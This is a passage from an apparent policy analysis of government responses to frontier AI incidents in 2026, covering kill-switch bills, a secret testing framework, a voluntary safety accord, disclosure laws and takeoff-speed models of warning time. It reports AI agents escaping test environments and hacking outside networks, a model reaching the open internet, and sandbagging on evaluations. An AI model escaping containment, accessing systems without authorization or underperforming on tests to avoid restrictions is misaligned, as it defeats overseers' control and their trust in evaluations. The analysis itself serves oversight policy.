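Lawmakers responded within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes three proposals, which would each strengthen a different department:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model does something risky that its developer did not intend.
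- A bill from six House members of both parties would require security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits.
- Senator Mark Warner wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release.

Only Warner's proposal would give power to a defense or intelligence agency. He made it before OpenAI's disclosure and afterward cited the incident as proof that he was right.

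The incidents also raised the possibility of lawsuits and prosecutions. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But criminal law usually depends on intent. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though a victim that had lost more might have been less forgiving.

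CAISI, the civilian testing office, was in a poor position to gain from any of this. After its dispute with the White House in May, it had orders to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, according to a report carried by KEYT, a California television station.

### The framework that companies could not photograph

The White House at first only monitored the situation. An official said on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was following developments. On August 4 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to discuss the voluntary framework for testing models before release. Trump had ordered the framework on June 2, seven weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped. The meeting's timing nevertheless made the framework look like a response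 to the break-ins, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, linked the two.

The companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. Axios reported in September that officials presented the final version at the meeting but let nobody scan or photograph it, so participants had to rely on memory. The framework contained no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. The July break-ins were such incidents, so they do not seem to have changed the framework much, though it may include private arrangements for handling them. In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described a network of connections between government and industry that could adapt to a breach and remedy it as quickly as possible, according to CyberScoop (2026).

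Critics disliked the White House's decision to keep its AI model evaluation framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller AI companies were also unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), and Senate Democrats called the administration's approach unpredictable (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Advocacy groups that otherwise praised the administration asked Trump to publish the text (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

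A Semafor columnist suspected that the government had little to hide because the framework was still so thin. One of Axios' sources partly supported this, saying that officials defined a covered model roughly by telling companies they would know one when they were building it. A vague framework could still matter in an emergency, since officials could interpret it broadly, but it is poor evidence that the security agencies had taken firm control by August.

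### Public alarm and the September accord

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention to the risks surged.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

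1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

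Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

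The Accord gives no government agency access to a model, so it falls below the first level on the scale from testing access to ownership. It may make stronger control less likely for a while, since officials can respond to the next incident by pointing to audits already under way. But the companies have now put in writing what they are supposed to prevent, so if another agent hacks a stranger's network, critics can say that self-policing has failed by the companies' own standard.

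Security officials gained a larger role in October, when Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had led the department's case against Anthropic. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he vowed that month to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Michael could not impose export controls on AI models himself, because that power belongs to the Commerce Department, but after the events of June the companies had reason to take his threat seriously.

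On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A task force under an intelligence official was thus setting deadlines for promises that had been voluntary and undated. This is a small step toward national-security control, because the companies still hire the auditors and decide what to build and release.

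### What officials linked to the incidents

Most of these steps came after the break-ins, but officials explicitly connected only a few of them. The table separates the two.

| Step in 2026 | Connection to the break-ins |
|---|---|
| Kratsios's briefing and monitoring, July | Explicit |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Explicit; Lieu cited a model that had "gone rogue" |
| House bill on security audits, July | Followed within days |
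| Warner's proposal for NSA testing, July | Came first; Warner cited the break-in afterward |
| Testing framework, shown to companies in August | Trump ordered it before the disclosures |
| Accord, September | Its wording covers such incidents; journalists made the connection |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | No clear connection |
| Michael's threat, October | About cooperation with the government in general |
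| Deadlines for safety teams and auditors, December | Indirect; they carry out the Accord |

The Accord is the hardest case to judge. Its clause about unintended hacking suggests that the drafters had the July incidents in mind, and three of the six signatories had disclosed such incidents. Basu interprets the Accord as Washington's response to them. Yet Trump already preferred self-regulation, and Amodei and Altman had both supported outside evaluation earlier in September. The break-ins probably explain the agreement's timing and its mention of hacking, but they explain much less about why it was voluntary.

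### Leaks and resignations as triggers

A whistleblower can quickly turn a company's internal problem into a political one. In *AI 2027*, a leaked safety memo leads to the joint Oversight Committee. The leak has this effect because the company has concealed signs that its model is working against the company.

The closest real case came on the day of the Accord, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report can hardly have influenced an agreement signed the same day, and there is no public sign that any agency gained power over OpenAI because of it. There was less for a leaker to reveal because OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in and, in August, published a long account of what went wrong, including the signs its staff had seen in May. The report still made OpenAI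 look worse, because it said executives had ignored warnings rather than missed them.

In its prospectus, which also leaked that week, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company was going to publish the document anyway, and its leaders had given similar warnings for years.

Leaks are probably more dangerous to a company when they contradict what it has told officials. The dispute over Anthropic's list of Mythos users showed how angry officials can get when they feel misled. Voluntary disclosure gives officials little protection against a company that misleads them, so discovering one serious deception could persuade them to demand access by law.

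Who receives the information also matters. When information leaks to a newspaper, Congress, courts and rival companies can all use it openly. Only a few officials are allowed to see a private tip to an intelligence agency, and they can act on it without public debate. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June was private, and the export order came a day later.

Resignations are a weaker trigger because they show that an insider is worried, but often not what the insider knows. Coxon's warning about extinction was much broader than anything in the Accord, which suggests that the warning added to the pressure but didn't shape the remedy. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. His departure came too late to affect the Accord.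 Resignations can also make later leaks less likely, because people who leave no longer see what happens inside.

### How large would an incident have to be?

The size of the harm does not explain how the government responded to these incidents in 2026. In June, a bypass that outside experts considered minor led the government to order a shutdown within about a day. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a company and took private data, but the government issued no such order.

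One explanation for this is that in June officials feared what millions of users might do with a model on sale, while the July incidents happened inside tests that the companies had stopped by the time they told anyone. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a model that was never for sale, so an order to withdraw it from customers would have achieved nothing. Favoritism toward OpenAI is a weaker explanation, because officials also took no such action over Anthropic's break-ins, although they had punished Anthropic twice that year.

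The Kill Switch Act is meant for models that put human life or the economy at risk, which gives one idea of where legislators would set the threshold. OpenAI's agents clearly did something risky that the company had not intended, but they probably did not endanger lives or the economy. Even with the law in force, Homeland Security might have left the matter to OpenAI. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, instead rates such incidents on a scale of loss of control, and puts three of the summer's cases at Level 2. Officials could use a scale like this to decide beforehand what each level requires, which is easier than arguing about it during an emergency.

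More break-ins of the same kind would probably lead to mandatory reporting before they led to a government takeover. Officials will eventually stop believing companies that keep promising better test environments. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, wants the law to require incident reporting, and wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents and have a response ready. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

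An accident that killed people or shut down banks for days would be much harder to leave to the companies. Congress might then pass something like the Kill Switch Act within weeks, and officials could demand access to the model that caused the accident. This would greatly increase government power, but much of that power would probably go to Homeland Security, the Energy Department (as in the AI Futures Project's hospital scenario) or a new civilian agency.

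A smaller incident could give the defense and intelligence agencies a stronger case for control if it happened on their own networks. If an agent got into a classified system without permission, the NSA and the Pentagon would lead the response from the start, even if it hurt nobody. They would also lead if an American company's agent broke into a Russian or Chinese military network, because the president would need to convince a rival government that it was not an attack. The agencies' case would also be stronger if the developer could not stop its agent or refused to.

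These are guesses, since no AI agent has yet caused a disaster. In 2026, officials tolerated break-ins with limited damage when the companies came forward and fixed the problem, but that is little evidence of how they would react to deaths. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If the next serious incident involves an agent that anyone can download, putting guards and officials inside OpenAI or Anthropic would do little to prevent another.

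## Who can see a trigger coming

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, and the public learned last whose agents they were. Whoever learns of a trigger first can act on it, keep it quiet or pass it on, and outsiders who learn of it last can't forecast it.

The table compares eight triggers. Warning time runs from the first visible sign of a trigger to the trigger itself. The estimates are rough, and several are based on a single case.

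| Trigger | Best leading indicator | First observer | Typical warning time | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model becomes very good at hacking | Results on simulated networks | Developer | Months for the trend, none for a sudden jump | Test networks that nobody defends |
| Someone gets past a public model's safeguards | Public release of a model with dangerous abilities | Whoever finds the bypass | Days | Harmless bypasses |
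| A model helps with biological or chemical weapons | Expert question tests, then trials with people | Developer | Months | High scores that don't carry over to the laboratory |
| Theft of model weights | Smaller intrusions at AI companies | An intelligence agency, the company or nobody | Usually none | Distillation mistaken for theft |
| China catches up or leads | Chinese and American scores on the same tests | The public, if the weights are open | Months | Models tuned to the tests |
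| Dispute over military use | Contract terms and public deadlines | The company and the Pentagon | Weeks | Ordinary bargaining |
| AI speeds up AI research | The developer's internal measures of progress | Developer | Months, with no clear end point | Choice of baseline and benchmarks |
| Accident caused by an AI agent | Smaller escapes during testing | Developer or victim | Weeks inside the company, none outside | Faulty test setups |

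The developer usually sees a dangerous ability first because it has the model before anyone else. The public can best see a trigger coming when it involves an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test, or a dispute that both sides conduct publicly. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use", for example, came seven weeks before his deadline for Anthropic.

Outside evaluators are seldom the first to see a trigger coming. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, describes one case in which they were in a letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna 2026). He writes that in August a researcher reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

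A good indicator of a dangerous ability can still be a poor indicator of government control. For example, no company announcement about a biological or chemical threshold has so far been followed by government control.

### What the government stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the civilian testing office, to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's June 2 order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and acted as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

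CAISI kept testing, and it seems to have examined Anthropic's model days before the export order took the model offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's results had little influence on the order. So even someone who had read those results in June might not have expected it.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and argued that open findings help other researchers. He praised the NSA's expertise, wanted it to work alongside CAISI, and did not object to its new role. This suggests that the dispute over publication is partly separate from the dispute over which agency should lead.

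Publication did not stop completely. On July 23, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models," which the study does not name, reached step 28.5.

In October the company Scale AI published a chemistry test developed with CAISI, an office now abbreviated CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions, and that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. In November the office asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift.

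CAISI still publishes methods and some results on Chinese models, but it apparently no longer reports on named American ones. Its coverage of Chinese models has also shrunk. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in those models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

Britain's institute, AISI, fills part of the gap. It publishes hacking results for named American models and has also tested leading Chinese open-weight models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Americans who want an official account of how well American models hack now depend largely on a foreign government, which itself needs the companies' cooperation.

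Evidence about military uses has also become harder to get. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must by law post its annual reports online. But according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. Those reports would have been an obvious place to look for signs that an AI weapon had performed far better than expected in tests.

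### Inferring a secret threshold from its effects

The NSA's hacking benchmark is classified, and the NSA can keep its threshold secret too. Suppose someone forecasts that the NSA will designate a covered frontier model by a certain date, and the date passes without an announcement. It may be that no model reached the threshold, that one did and its developer cooperated without telling anyone, or that officials moved the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so they cannot score the forecast.

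The White House planned to show its testing framework only to participating companies, leaving allies and researchers to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to learn what the framework contains, who takes part and what law it is based on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, but almost nothing was legible except two officials' names (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

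On October 30 the government withheld all 30 remaining records it had found. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But it had to provide an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI companies identifying the partners cleared for early access to "a covered model".

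The public learned at the end of October that officials had been clearing partners for a covered model since June. The earliest message came a day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and may well be about that model. This doesn't prove that the NSA had designated any model by then. Officials had until August to set the threshold, so they may have been using the word "covered" loosely, or whoever compiled the index may have added the word later.

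Other effects are visible sooner but harder to interpret, because a company may delay a launch or restrict its customers for its own reasons. The public knows that the government was behind GPT-5.6's limited release mainly because OpenAI announced it. A forecast is therefore easier to check if it concerns something outsiders would see, such as a developer announcing that it has held back a model at the government's request.

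The government has some grounds for secrecy. It told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. A published hacking test could also show foreign states which attacks American officials fear most. These are good reasons to hide test questions and customers' names, but weaker reasons to hide how many models the government has designated or what a company must do afterward.

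### What disclosure laws reveal

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws that cover unreleased models.

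Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot get these reports through records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary once a year, which is too late and too general to serve as a warning.

The California law also probably would not require a company to report the theft that forecasters worry about, in which a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and quietly studies them. Under the law, copying the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but does not take effect until January 2027.

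The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice, possibly before training ends. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10^25 computing operations in training. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 also gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of model weights. European regulators could therefore learn of a theft at an American company before Congress does.

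Most of this information goes to officials, and the public sees little of it before a model's release. The laws still matter for national-security control because they let civilian bodies get information without relying on American security agencies. If California or the Commission already knows about an incident, neither the company nor the NSA can easily keep the incident to itself.

In 2026, Anthropic told investors before its share sale that it had met its own threshold for automated research. That disclosure, made under securities law, was the year's clearest public warning on the subject.

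### Unreleased models and missed abilities

Developers use their newest models well before the public can. Anthropic's researchers were rating Mythos Preview's effect on their work in March 2026, and the public first got a comparable model on June 9, at least ten weeks later. At the pace the British institute estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 40% in ten weeks.

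Some models are never released, including the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. Someone who followed only released models would have had no warning of either. The government sometimes knows more than the public, since CAISI had tested several unreleased models by May. A restriction that looks like an overreaction to a released model may therefore be a response to one that outsiders have never seen.

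Tests can also miss abilities a model has. Safeguards make a model refuse tasks it could do, so CAISI and the British institute switched them off for the American models in their July study. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their tests on it, and they based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Tests can also miss a capability by chance. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A model with a one-in-ten success rate has about a 35% chance of failing all ten, so the testers could easily have concluded that K3 couldn't do it. A real attacker can keep trying. A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it recognizes a test and has learned that a high score brings restrictions.

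These errors delay an alarm. An alarm can also come too early, when a model scores better than it should because its training data included similar questions. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the company held back its chemistry data for this reason.

### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

One remedy for both secrecy and surprise is to decide in advance what a given test result will lead to. People in AI policy call this an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified capability, its developer or the government must take a specified step. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and automated research are if-then commitments, but they bind only Anthropic.

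The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write rules for the government too. Its proposal might give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of that power would require public disclosure, a company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

A published threshold would let forecasters estimate whether a model will pass a particular test by a particular date, instead of guessing when officials will become alarmed. Test scores are easier to forecast because they follow a trend, which officials' moods mostly don't. A threshold would also make it easier to tell when a stated trigger is a pretext for government control.

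There are serious objections to a fixed capability threshold. In 2026, a fixed threshold for hacking would have been out of date within months. Developers might also train a model to score just below the threshold. A capability rule would not have covered the June export order, which followed a reported failure of safeguards. And an administration that likes to bargain case by case has little reason to commit itself to a fixed rule.

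Officials could solve part of this problem by publishing the threshold and the consequences of crossing it while keeping the questions secret. They could also announce, after a delay, how many models had crossed the threshold. That would reveal almost nothing to an attacker but would at least let forecasters check whether they had been right.

Congress may not act until something goes wrong. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might surge after "some scary thing happens". Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, possibly to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. A move to the Pentagon would be a step toward national-security control. If the move required a law, outsiders could see it coming because Congress would have to debate and pass a bill.

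## How takeoff speed changes each trigger

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes many years, and a fast one takes about a year or less. The speed affects which triggers are likely to come first. It also affects whether officials could respond in time, because a few months' warning of a dangerous ability helps little if AI makes years of progress in those months.

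### How fast forecasters expect takeoff to be

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional at virtually every mental task. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that this interval would last under a year and a 60% chance that it would last under three years. On the AXRP podcast, he put his median at two years, with about a 20% chance of ten years or more. In *AI 2027*, the interval lasts nine months, from March to December 2027.

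The newer estimates are slower mainly because of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A takeoff accelerates if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the 2025 model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved, though the doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project also began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's forecast is faster than the model's, mostly because AI may also speed up chip production and the wider economy.

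In the 2025 model, takeoffs that start early also tend to be fast. Kokotajlo doubts this, because a later takeoff would start with much more computing power. If the model is right, the fastest takeoffs would come while officials still had few tools beyond those of 2026. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as the median date for AI to take over AI research completely.

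In 2025, Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought guessed that AI which automates its own research would probably fit more than three years of ordinary progress into one year, but probably not more than ten.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect much slower change, with the main economic and social effects unfolding "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan treats inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them as separate stages, with a big gap between models and products. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists things that slow adoption, including court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. In 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the view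 unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself.

The skeptics are mostly predicting how fast the economy will change, while the AI Futures Project is predicting how fast AI models will improve. Security triggers depend more on the models. A model that can hack may matter to a spy agency before it is widely used in the economy, and the NSA was using Mythos within weeks of its announcement. Several triggers could happen quickly even if most workplaces change slowly.

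It is also unclear whether a takeoff has begun. In August 2026 the think tank IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster growth since Mythos but Epoch AI's independent ones did not. It added that fully automated research might only sustain the current trend. METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports the view that growth has sped up, but only at one company. A member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, put the overall speed-up in research at under 50% but expected it to rise dramatically around the time AI does all the research. If so, officials would have little experience with fast progress before they had to respond to it.

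### When a warning comes too late

Suppose a warning sign appears g months of normal progress before a dangerous ability. The sign might be a model that completes half of a simulated attack, and the ability might be completing all of it. If AI as a whole improves m times as fast as normal, the ability arrives g/m months after the sign. A government's response lag, L, is the number of months from when it learns of the sign to when its action takes effect. The government acts in time only if L is less than g/m, so m must be below g/L.

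If a sign comes a year ahead at the normal pace (g = 12), a government that needs two months to respond can cope with progress up to 6 times as fast as normal, but one that needs ten months can cope with only 1.2 times. These numbers are illustrative, but such lags are realistic. Trump signed the June 2026 order on hacking eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and NASA opened a year after Sputnik.

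The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress, so it can be higher than m before officials run out of time. The table shows both limits for a sign that comes a year ahead.

| Response lag | Fastest overall progress that leaves enough time | Same limit as a progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 times normal | 11 |
| 6 months | 2 times normal | 3 |
| 10 months | 1.2 times normal | 1.4 |

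This extra room shrinks if AI also speeds up chip production, because progress from computing power then accelerates too. It would not help much late in a takeoff anyway. When officials in *AI 2027* start to worry about the speed of research itself, the multiplier is 25. Overall progress is then 13 times as fast as normal, so a year's warning lasts only about four weeks. If METR is right about Anthropic, a year's warning there is already down to about six months.

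A government that misses the deadline can still take control, but by then the model will already have the ability. The Commerce Department did this with Mythos 5.

### Why the real limit could be lower or higher

The condition treats m as constant, but m rises during a takeoff. Suppose AI is improving at twice the normal pace when the sign appears, and officials need five months. If the pace holds steady, AI makes ten months of normal progress in that time, and officials are early enough. If the pace instead climbs evenly to four times normal, AI makes fifteen months of normal progress, and they are too late. Officials who plan around the current pace will therefore tend to overestimate how much time they have.

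They may also learn of the sign late. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to dates in the AI Futures Project's summer update. Counted from that date, the June order took 14 weeks instead of eight, and the fastest progress it could have kept up with drops from about 6 times the normal rate to a little under 4 times.

Training time slows a takeoff, but it can also reduce advance warning. If a company trains a new model every two months while AI improves at 6 times the normal pace, each model contains a year of normal progress. The warning sign and the dangerous ability could then appear in the same model. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps as large as Mythos come weekly or daily.

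Governments can respond faster if they prepare. The June export order took about a day because the legal instrument already existed. At that speed, officials could in theory keep up even if AI progress were hundreds of times faster than normal, though such an order would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own research.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends making it easier to use advanced AI in government, and teaching decision-makers about the problem early so that they need less time at crucial moments. AI advisers might help officials draft an order or check a company's claims faster, but they would do less to speed up a vote in Congress or a court hearing. Kokotajlo expects society as a whole to change at a rate between the speeds of AI and human thought, and governments probably will too.

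### Accidents in a short takeoff

A fast takeoff also leaves less time for accidents to happen. Suppose serious incidents occur independently, at a steady average rate of 2 a year. Over three years of AI progress at the normal pace, 6 incidents would be expected. At ten times the pace, the same progress would take less than four months, and only 0.6 would be expected. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number, so it would fall from over 99% to about 45%.

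| Pace of progress | Time taken | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 years | 6 | Over 99% | 94% |
| 3 times normal | 1 year | 2 | 86% | 32% |
| 10 times normal | 3.6 months | 0.6 | 45% | 2% |

These figures are also illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. The last column is there because a single event often fails to change policy. If officials act only after several incidents, a fast takeoff almost completely removes this trigger.

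The incident also has to come early enough for officials to respond. With a two-month lag and progress at ten times the normal pace, only an incident in the first seven weeks or so would leave time to act before the three years' worth of progress is complete. The chance of an incident in those weeks is about 23%.

This calculation's weakest assumption is that incidents occur at a steady rate. More capable agents can do more damage, and companies may run far more of them. IFP warns that serious harm becomes likelier if models improve much faster than companies' ability to monitor and control them. If AI progress were ten times as fast and incidents became five times as frequent, the chance of at least one would return to 95%. If incidents became ten times as frequent, the faster takeoff would not change the expected number of incidents.

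Takeoff speed might affect how severe the first alarming incident is more than how many incidents occur. In a slow takeoff, break-ins like those of July 2026 would probably come well before any deadly incident. In a fast takeoff, the first incident that officials treat as more than a company's engineering problem could be a disaster.

### Which triggers become likelier, rarer or too late

| Trigger | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
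|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Likely, often with time to repair software | Almost certain, often too late for defenders |
| Bypass of a public model's safeguards | Likely with each major release | Rarer |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Likely, with time for trials | Likely before trials can report |
| Theft of model weights | More attempts, better defenses | Fewer attempts, more drastic response |
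| China catches up or leads | Likelier | Rarer in fact, likelier as a fear |
| Dispute over military use | Likely to recur | Rarer but more coercive |
| AI speeds up AI research | Easy to ignore | Hard to ignore, probably too late |
| Accident caused by an AI agent | Likely, with small ones first | Less likely in time |

These are judgments. Defenders against hacking need calendar time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to take until mid-2027 to replace their vulnerable encryption, and at 6 times the normal pace, AI would make about three years of progress in six months. Officials already have a way to designate dangerous models, so they could probably restrict a release whether takeoff is fast or slow. But a fast takeoff would leave them with more flaws that attackers exploit before anyone can repair them.

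A bypass of safeguards set off the June export order, but this trigger requires outsiders to have access to the model. IFP points out that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public. If real companies did the same, outsiders couldn't find a bypass that would alarm officials, even though the models would be more dangerous than before.

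Evidence about biological weapons takes too long to gather in a fast takeoff. The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks. At 6 times the normal pace, AI would make about eleven months of progress during the trial alone. Officials would have to rely on tests of knowledge or wait for trial results that no longer described current models.

A slow takeoff gives spies more chances to steal weights, but it also gives companies the years they may need to build defenses against a foreign state. In a fast takeoff, if the leader improved at 6 times the normal pace, a stolen model would be a year of normal progress behind within two months. The thief could still use the model to speed up its own research, as China does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Prosecutions and sanctions would be too slow to prevent that, so officials would have more reason to consider sabotage abroad or mandatory security at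 home.

The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If the leading American developer sped up to 6 times the normal pace, a seven-month lag would equal three and a half years of normal progress. China would then be less likely to catch up unless it also sped up or stole a model. Leaders might not know this, however. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can do. A false report that Chinese AI was about to take off could lead to the same measures as a true one.

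Disputes over military use develop slowly, through contracts and court cases, so fewer would have time to develop in a fast takeoff, but those that did could be harsher. The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude. If AI progress were 6 times faster than normal, over three years' worth of progress would happen in that time. A government that could not accept such a delay would have a stronger reason to compel the supplier to cooperate.

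A speedup in AI research is easiest to detect once it is already large. People could dispute whether research had doubled in speed because they might disagree about the baseline, but a thirteenfold increase would be obvious to anyone with access to the company's data. By then, a government that had not prepared would have only weeks to act.

### Would speed force a takeover or prevent one?

On one view, a fast takeoff would push the government into an emergency takeover. Aschenbrenner expects the security state to step in as the race intensifies, and the president in *AI 2027* accepts far more drastic measures in November 2027 than in February. IFP worries that if serious harms appear before officials have a plan, a public backlash could push them into crude measures, such as a ban on AI data centers. Frightened officials could do this without understanding the technology, as long as they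 had some power they could use immediately.

The opposite view is that a fast takeoff would leave the government behind. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a 2025 workshop that tested both possibilities. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered the first AI that makes algorithmic research ten times as fast. Assuming that someone in the United States builds it first by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that the government would lead the project that builds it, meaning that the government would decide when training started and stopped and would acquire the finished model. If the government did lead, they gave a 46% chance that defense or intelligence agencies would be in charge. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 16% chance, under the same assumption, that security agencies would run the project.

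Four participants argued that such an AI could arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had implemented a plan. One added that the tenfold threshold might not grab officials' attention and that they might react only to a later milestone. Three thought officials would be more likely to acquire an AI after someone had built it and its importance was clear. However, three participants thought a project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching the United States.

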